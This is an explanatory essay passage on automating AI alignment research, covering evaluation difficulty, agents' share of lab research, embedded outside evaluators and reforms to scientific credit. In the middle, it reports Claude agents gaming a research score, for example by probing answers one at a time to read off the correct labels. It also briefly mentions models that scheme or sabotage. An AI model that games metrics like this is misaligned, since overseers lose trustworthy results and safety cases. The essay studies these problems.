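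## What does this mean for alignment research?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and how to detect when they don't. Failing to check results is probably more dangerous here than in most of science, because proof checkers can't verify most of the field's conclusions and researchers may discover a mistake only after a company has released a harmful system. AI agents already do some of the research, but nobody has shown that the way researchers earn credit has made any AI system less safe.

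### Which results can people check?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model deceives people. The easiest question is whether a score has improved, such as the model lying in 2% of tests instead of 8%. Carlsmith calls this "number go up" research. A harder question is whether training made the model more honest or only better at hiding its lies. This is "normal science", because researchers can investigate it with further experiments. The hardest question is whether all the results together justify releasing the model. Answering it is at least partly "conceptual research", which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it.

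These categories depend on how people check an idea, not on how original it is. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because physicists could test its predictions.

Carlsmith thinks people are fairly good at judging normal science, which includes a lot of alignment research. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, because they can look inside a model and run experiments at computer speed. People have a much worse record with conceptual questions, as the long-running disagreements in philosophy and politics suggest. Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing work in their field is good.

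People who can't judge the content of research often judge its source instead. A reader who can't follow the equations in a string theory textbook can still consider its authors' reputations and whether other physicists reviewed it. Reputation is weaker evidence when an AI agent wrote most of a safety argument and a respected researcher signed it, because readers can learn little about how the agent reasons from the researcher's earlier work.

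### How a wrong answer could look right

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could lead a company to believe a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work.

Scientists usually correct their mistakes because somebody eventually tests the idea. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether, and physicists abandoned the idea only after new experiments and the theory of relativity. In alignment, the decisive test would be to put the system where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to use safer substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can learn from them. Carlsmith draws a similar contrast with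 research on making AI more capable, where a company can try again after a failed training run. A company that relies on a flawed safety case (an evidence-based argument that a system is safe) may not be able to correct its mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find than human researchers' mistakes. Developers train agents to produce work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain are the ones people tend to miss. Agents will also make some errors that a human researcher would be unlikely to make. For example, an agent testing whether a model secretly pursues its own goals might name the file "scheming_test.py", and the model could infer from the name what the test is for.

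Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistakes. In a hypothetical case, a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous. The model then passes three tests, each of which would miss a dangerous model one time in ten and would never fail a safe one. If the tests' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 1 in 4,000. But suppose there is a 5% chance that a dangerous model would pass all three for the same reason, perhaps because one agent designed them all. Each test still misses one dangerous model in ten, but the remaining risk is about 1 in 80. A company that assumed the mistakes were unrelated would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 50, even if it reported every test result accurately.

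Sometimes an AI system also helps to evaluate its own work. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic relied partly on Claude's own ratings to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate may be roughly right, but people who doubt Claude's judgement have a reason to doubt the estimate.

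### The optimistic reply

Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways of judging the conceptual work. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with the model's help. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI helps people find them. They could also train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones that people can still mark, and use the pattern to predict how it will do on problems nobody can mark.

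He sets a limited target of AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. People wouldn't have to evaluate a superintelligence's work to reach it. Companies also have commercial reasons to help, because to automate biology or business strategy they need to judge work that has no simple score.

Bowkis and colleagues consider similar methods the leading candidates but think they face unsolved problems. One difficulty is that most of these experiments need questions with known answers. Whether a method that works on those questions will also work on unanswered ones is partly a conceptual judgement. Carlsmith's plan therefore gives good reason to expect better tools for checking, but less reason to expect that people will notice when the tools stop working.

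### How much of the research do agents do?

OpenAI published figures on its own research in *Research acceleration* (November 2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

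These figures cover AI research in general, not just alignment. They include only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and OpenAI warned that those choices may have changed over the period. The Rundown AI reports that researchers also complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They looked at ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra and credited those ideas to people, but said OpenAI's coding tool Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

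Anthropic has tested agents directly on an alignment problem that people may face with very capable AI, which is how to supervise a system that is better at a task than they are. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude agents a small version of this problem, in which a weak model labelled the training examples for a stronger one. The models' main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

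The score was the share of the gap between the two models that a method recovered. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one would reach 80% if trained on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 70% using only the weak model's labels has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents then worked for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they put in a total of 800 hours, could start from the humans' code, and were free to invent new methods. People also gave each agent a different rough direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and made slower progress, much like the chemists in Kitcher's example who all choose the most promising method.

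The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often the correct one.
- On programming questions, they ran the code to see whether it worked and ignored the weak model's labels.
- They retrained models from many random starting points and kept whichever scored best.
- They changed one answer at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct labels for the examples they were least sure about.

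None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. The researchers used the chat task for the main result because it was harder to game. But the agents could submit answers as often as they liked, so 0.97 probably overstates how well their methods would do on new data.

The results on other problems were mixed. The best method also worked on the mathematics and programming tasks, while another worked on mathematics but not programming. When the team tried one of the agents' leading ideas on a much larger Claude model with Anthropic's real training system, the result improved by half a point, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they didn't adapt the idea well enough.

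The experiment supports Carlsmith's view that agents can do alignment research when they have a good score to aim at. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is now designing tests that agents can't game. They could still understand the agents' methods, in much less time than it would have taken to invent them. They expect the methods to become harder to understand if developers reward agents only for results. In a later experiment, Claude trained models to do better on public tests of problems such as deception, and Anthropic acknowledged that measuring success in alignment research is "enormously challenging".

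### What earns credit in alignment research?

Alignment researchers can publish without a referee's approval. Wen and colleagues published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Bowkis and colleagues posted a preprint, and Carlsmith put his essay on Substack. Companies also publish long reports on the risks of their own models. In April 2025, Carlsmith gave a talk at Anthropic on the subject of his essay, and he later announced on an internet forum that he was leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to work at Anthropic, according to his profile. Public writing may well help people get jobs at AI companies, but it is unclear whether it helped him.

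These ways of publishing probably reward new methods, surprising findings and clear arguments more than replications. This is a guess based on the rest of science, because there seems to be no study of hiring or promotion in alignment research. Some useful work earns no public credit because companies keep it secret. A researcher who finds a serious weakness in an unreleased model may be able to tell only colleagues, which also prevents outsiders from checking the work.

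Wen and colleagues released their code, data and test environment, so anyone with a similar budget could run the agents again. But only people with access to Anthropic's training system could have done the production test, which arguably matters most for real models. The team reported that test's disappointing result but left it out of their opening summary, where they gave the score of 0.97.

Criticism has had an effect in at least one clear case. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which dealt with the danger of a catastrophe from Claude automating research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. However, METR's staff review companies' claims as part of their jobs, so this case doesn't show that a doctoral student would be rewarded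 much for spending six months failing to reproduce a famous alignment result.

Nobody seems to have counted the people who could referee this work. Carlsmith notes that the field is young and has few experts who can give feedback. Even they can't fully check a company's report without seeing the evidence. METR pointed out that the February report relied on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had not published. The number of referees could fall if relying on agents keeps newcomers from learning to find errors, as the programming experiments suggest it might.

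At least more people are working on the subject. OpenAI's count of contributions to safety and alignment, measured in weeks of work, rose 77% between January and September 2026, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI attributed the increase to new staff, transfers from other teams and the aftermath of a July hacking incident involving its agents and the AI company Hugging Face. But the count doesn't show how much of this work was checking, and these researchers would have to judge their own employer's models.

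### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing in outside evaluators to do some of this checking as a job. Six METR employees received equipment and workspace at Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help people do harm. Instead, evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

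In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. METR is working with both companies, which may mean that few organisations can do this work.

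The arrangement removes one of the main reasons scientists neglect checking. The evaluators are doing their jobs whether or not they discover anything new, and they can put their organisation's name on a report. But if a company redacts the evidence, readers have trouble telling a thorough evaluation from a careless one.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, shows how much readers may have to take on trust. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. However, METR said that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers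 move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't judge it for themselves. Outsiders also can't repeat a test without seeing how it worked. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reported.

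Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. In September, after Anthropic's chief executive proposed the arrangement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that the company can't take away. METR had already disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR also says that AI companies have given it free access to their models. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but anyone who works inside a company using its equipment depends on it to some extent.

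METR's criticism of the February report suggests these ties don't stop it from disagreeing with Anthropic. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because evaluators who know the company can end their access have a reason to be careful about what they say, even if the company never threatens to.

### Does the credit system make AI less safe?

Suppose a company released a dangerous model because of a mistake in its alignment research. The credit system would be partly to blame if a check would have caught the mistake but someone skipped it because it would have earned them too little credit. There is no documented case of this.

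There is good evidence that agents can do some alignment research, that they game scores while doing it, and that companies keep important evidence from outside experts. The claim that alignment researchers skip checks because checking earns little credit is an inference from Heesen's model and from other sciences. AI may be adding to the temptation to skip checks by speeding up writing more than checking. But that temptation may be weaker in alignment research, since a researcher who exposed a serious flaw in a well-known safety claim would probably become famous.

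More checking also might not prevent the worst mistakes. Extra reviewers would probably catch a gamed score or a badly named test file, but they would be less useful if Bowkis and colleagues are right that the agents will make some errors that human reviewers consistently miss.

Commercial pressure could lead to the same accident even if the credit system played no part. A company that wants to release a model before its rivals has a reason to accept an optimistic safety assessment, even if the researchers who wrote it would have earned as much credit for a pessimistic one.

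## Which changes to the credit system have been proposed?

Most of the changes researchers have proposed would either show who did what, through fuller contribution statements and records of AI sessions, or reward careful checking, by paying or promoting the people who do it or publishing their work. Funders and preprint sites have also started to limit how much each person can submit. None of these changes would yet let many young researchers build a career on checking.

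### Listing what the AI did

Many journals already publish a statement of each author's part in a paper, but these statements have no place for an AI system. They often use the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), a list of 14 roles such as software, validation and supervision. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026) cites a count showing that 22.5% of the papers published in 2024 with full text in one large database, or about 850,000, included CRediT roles. The statements are partly meant to expose "ghost" authors, who did work but got no credit, and "gift" authors, who got credit without doing any.

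*LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* proposes an extension called CRediT-AIR, which gives AI a score from 0 to 5 for each role. A score of 1 means occasional suggestions, 3 means a substantial contribution alongside extensive human work, and 5 means the AI worked largely on its own. The AI still doesn't become an author. Stefano Bianchini and Georgiana-Ioana Coroama, who devised the scheme, tried it on their own paper. They gave AI its highest scores for software, data curation and figures, 3 for the first draft, and 0 for supervision and funding. Part of their conclusion is a summary of the findings written by ChatGPT and labeled as such.

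Bianchini and Coroama also examined CRediT statements from 117,211 papers in the journal *PLOS ONE*. From 2022 to 2025, the share of a paper's authors credited with writing fell by 2.7 percentage points, and the share credited with developing ideas fell by 2.6 points. Researchers may be using AI for work that a colleague would once have done, but the statements don't record AI use, so they can't be used to confirm this.

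Authors would fill in the AI scores themselves, so they could understate AI's role, as they can in other disclosures. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) proposes requiring disclosure but having mathematicians judge a theorem on its merits, however it was found, so that authors have less to lose by being honest. That seems right for judging the theorem, but a hiring committee also has to judge the person.

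Other proposals would record AI's part in more detail. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) would describe AI's part in individual sections or paragraphs. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which is about information theory, suggests recording it for each important component, such as a lemma or a construction. It also grades how well people have checked the argument. A proof with a key lemma supplied by AI can get the grade A-1 if its authors have verified the complete argument analytically, but a human proof that relies on an unchecked AI lemma can't. Because the grades show how well a proof has been checked, they give authors some reason to check it.

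Readers may also not know that an author is an AI. *AICID* (2026) describes Project Rachel, in which an AI entity published over a dozen papers, accumulated citations and was invited to review. *AICID* proposes a unique identifier for each AI scientist, so that readers can trace a bad paper to whoever operated the system. People who want to hide their use of AI would have little reason to register it.

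### One paper's credits under three systems

Suppose Ines publishes the borrowed-idea proof with a doctoral student, Mateo. Ines had the strategy, and an AI system supplied the central construction and a lemma. Mateo spent three months checking the whole argument and repaired a gap in the lemma. Hanna, an anonymous referee, then found another mistake. The credits might read like this:

| What happened | Present rules, with a short disclosure | CRediT-AIR | Record of components |
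|---|---|---|---|
| Ines devised the strategy | Ines is an author | Conceptualization: Ines, AI 2 | Strategy: Ines |
| AI supplied the construction | "We used AI to help develop the proof" | Part of the 2 above | Central construction: AI |
| Mateo repaired the AI's lemma | Mateo is an author | Formal analysis: Mateo, AI 3 | Lemma: AI, corrected by Mateo |
| Mateo checked the argument | No separate mention | Validation: Mateo, AI 0 | Complete argument verified: A-1 |
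| Hanna found a mistake | Thanks to an anonymous referee | The same | The same |

CRediT-AIR shows that Mateo did the checking, but it records the paper's most important idea only as a score of 2. The record of components identifies that idea clearly. All three systems give Hanna almost no credit, although she may have saved the paper.

### Keeping the prompts and drafts

A fuller record could include the prompts, drafts and failed attempts behind a result. The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) argues that real research produces data, code, version histories and AI records, which honest researchers can attach with little effort. She would let well-documented papers through faster and examine others more closely. She also thinks convincing records are hard to fake in large numbers. Faking them may not stay hard, since an agent that can write a paper can probably invent its earlier drafts too.

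*Recursive Reasoning Exploration* (2026) proposes a shared graph that keeps rejected conjectures and the counterexamples that refuted them. It would give separate credit for formulating the problem, drafting the argument, checking it and accepting it.

Kornai (2026), in *ClawXiv*, has tried keeping an archive of signed versions. The project's own paper dates each AI contribution, such as Claude's work on economics and governance between 9 and 11 March 2026. The byline also lists Claude, which most journals would not allow. Kornai reviewed and accepted every AI revision and takes responsibility for all versions. None of the AI co-authors controlled its own signing key, so the signatures can't show that an AI system independently approved anything.

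Logs of AI sessions could show who did what better than any contribution statement, but only if they are complete. A researcher could get the central idea from an AI in a private chat, then type it into the logged session as their own. Someone also has to read the logs, which adds to the work of checking without rewarding it.

Full logs can also expose unpublished ideas. Two weeks of Ines's sessions might contain three abandoned approaches and the plan for her next paper, and a rival's agents could start working on these the day the journal published the logs. She could instead deposit the logs with a neutral body that opens them only in a dispute. That would protect her ideas, but readers would learn nothing from the logs.

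### Rewarding people who check

The simplest proposal is to pay referees. The journal *Critical Care Medicine* tested this by offering $250 to some of the people it invited to review. About 53% of those offered payment agreed, compared with 48% of the others. The paid reports arrived about a day sooner and were of similar quality. That is a small gain for the money. Paying $250 for each of three reviews on 60,000 submissions would cost ICLR $45 million, and the payments would not strengthen any referee's case for a permanent job.

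Publishing peer review reports would let referees show what they had done. *Nature* began doing this in June 2025 for all newly submitted papers that it publishes, but referees stay anonymous unless they choose to sign. Signing a harsh report is risky for a junior researcher, because a criticized author may later sit on a hiring committee.

For replication, some journals offer registered reports. Researchers submit a plan, referees assess it, and the journal promises to publish the results whatever they are, provided the researchers follow the plan, so a failed replication can still be published. Some evidence suggests that this changes what gets published. In 2021, the psychologist Anne Scheel and colleagues compared psychology papers and found that 96% of ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, but only 44% of registered reports did. Some of that gap could come from researchers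 choosing riskier hypotheses for registered reports. Even with registered reports, replicators would still compete for jobs against people with new discoveries.

Mathematicians already reward some exposition. Since 1948, the Bourbaki seminar in Paris has invited speakers to explain other people's results, and an invitation is an honour. But the seminar covers only a few results a year, and few people would spend months explaining an ordinary AI proof in the hope of an invitation.

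These proposals do more for checking than contribution statements do, but they mostly offer a small payment or one more line on a CV. For checking to become a career, universities would have to hire and promote people for it. AI companies already pay evaluators to do this kind of work.

### Separate venues and labels

Agents4Science, the conference that required AI first authors, is the best-known trial of a separate venue for AI-generated research. It had problems with invented references, which suggests that being open about AI use doesn't ensure careful checking.

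A label on papers in ordinary journals would reach more readers, but many authors who use AI would probably leave it off, as they do with disclosure statements. Readers would also learn little from a single label about work done partly by people and partly by AI. Ines's proof would get the same label whether the AI had supplied the central construction or repaired one lemma. If readers came to see the label as a sign of poor quality, researchers with good papers would avoid it.

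### Limits on volume

Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has accepted at most six applications a year from each lead investigator. An application counts towards the limit only for its lead investigators, according to Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026). In its notice, NIH (2025) said there was evidence that AI had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. NIH also does not consider applications substantially developed by AI to be the applicant's original ideas. If it detects such use after making an award, it may end the grant.

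NIH's cap of six applications per year affects few people. Only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025). The cap should stop the most extreme cases, but an investigator who used to submit two careful applications could now submit six careless ones without exceeding it.

arXiv began with particular kinds of paper. In October 2025, *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that review articles and position papers in computer science would have to pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv would consider them. 404 Media quotes arXiv's complaint that low-effort submissions were "little more than annotated bibliographies". The rule moves the work of checking from arXiv's volunteers to referees, who are mostly unpaid too. It also conflicts with proposals to reward exposition, because a good review article is exposition and its author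 now has to wait longer to share it there.

Submissions kept rising, and in January 2026 arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author. Previously, they had needed only an academic email address (Gault, 2026). Submissions reached 40,363 in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and generated almost 9,000 support tickets. From 1 October, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month and three active ones at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

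The limit weakens the incentive to skip checking. In the earlier hypothetical example, an author with AI could finish either five checked papers or thirty unchecked ones in thirty weeks. With a limit of two papers a month, the same author could post only about fourteen unchecked papers, so skipping the check would multiply output by about three instead of six. A limit of five papers over those thirty weeks would remove the advantage, but it would also hold back people who can check their work quickly.

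Avasthi objects that the limit applies to everyone, although arXiv itself blames a small share of authors. The limit counts only a paper's submitter, not its co-authors, so a company selling fake papers can get around it by rotating submitters. Rejected papers count too, which gives authors a reason to hold back unusual work. She also defends short papers on negative results and partial findings, which can help other laboratories but now use up one of a submitter's two allowed submissions. Replications could suffer in the same way. Limits on volume ease moderators' work somewhat and reduce the advantage of rushing, but they don't show who did what or reward careful checking.

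### Judging people by what they can explain

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they could give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it and attribute the ideas properly. Under this rule, a proof that nobody can explain is incomplete even if Lean has verified it, so Ines could not publish the overnight proof until she understood it well enough to explain it.

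Hiring committees could question candidates about their best paper, much as universities have long examined doctoral students orally. Interviews at TMLR revealed that some authors could not explain their own submissions. Committees could also give candidates an unfamiliar argument with a planted mistake and ask them to find it. This second test would reward skill at checking, which publication counts mostly don't.

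Being able to explain an idea is weak evidence of having had it, though. Ines could study the overnight proof for six months and give an excellent talk about it. She would deserve credit for understanding it, but the talk wouldn't show that an AI system had found it. Interviews also take time and favour confident speakers. The publication rule, applied strictly, would have delayed the Riemann proof, even though many other results depend on the hypothesis.

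In a narrative CV, researchers describe their contributions in prose instead of listing papers. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, uses a version in which applicants can describe how they have trained colleagues and served the research community. A mathematician could use it to describe a year spent finding errors in AI-generated proofs. The main difficulty is that AI can write an impressive narrative in minutes, so a committee would still need to interview the candidate.

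### Sharing access to the strongest models

Credit is a weaker measure of a researcher's skill if it depends on which models they can use. The anonymous *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) expresses concern about the power that companies with large computing resources have over academic researchers. Since 2024, a US government pilot called the National AI Research Resource has given researchers computing time and AI tools, some of them donated by companies. But computing time doesn't give researchers access to the unreleased models that companies use for their own mathematics.

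AI companies could share such models the way astronomers share the Hubble Space Telescope, where panels award time after reading proposals without the applicants' names. OpenAI estimates that a run like the Navier–Stokes one costs $15 million, so a public fund of $150 million a year would pay for only ten runs, and most mathematicians would still miss out. Companies may also be withholding a model because they think it is unsafe to release.

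Wider access would make credit better evidence of a researcher's own ability, though it wouldn't show who did what. It could also help people who check results if the panels reserved some of the time for them. Researchers would still have to trust the company with their unpublished ideas.
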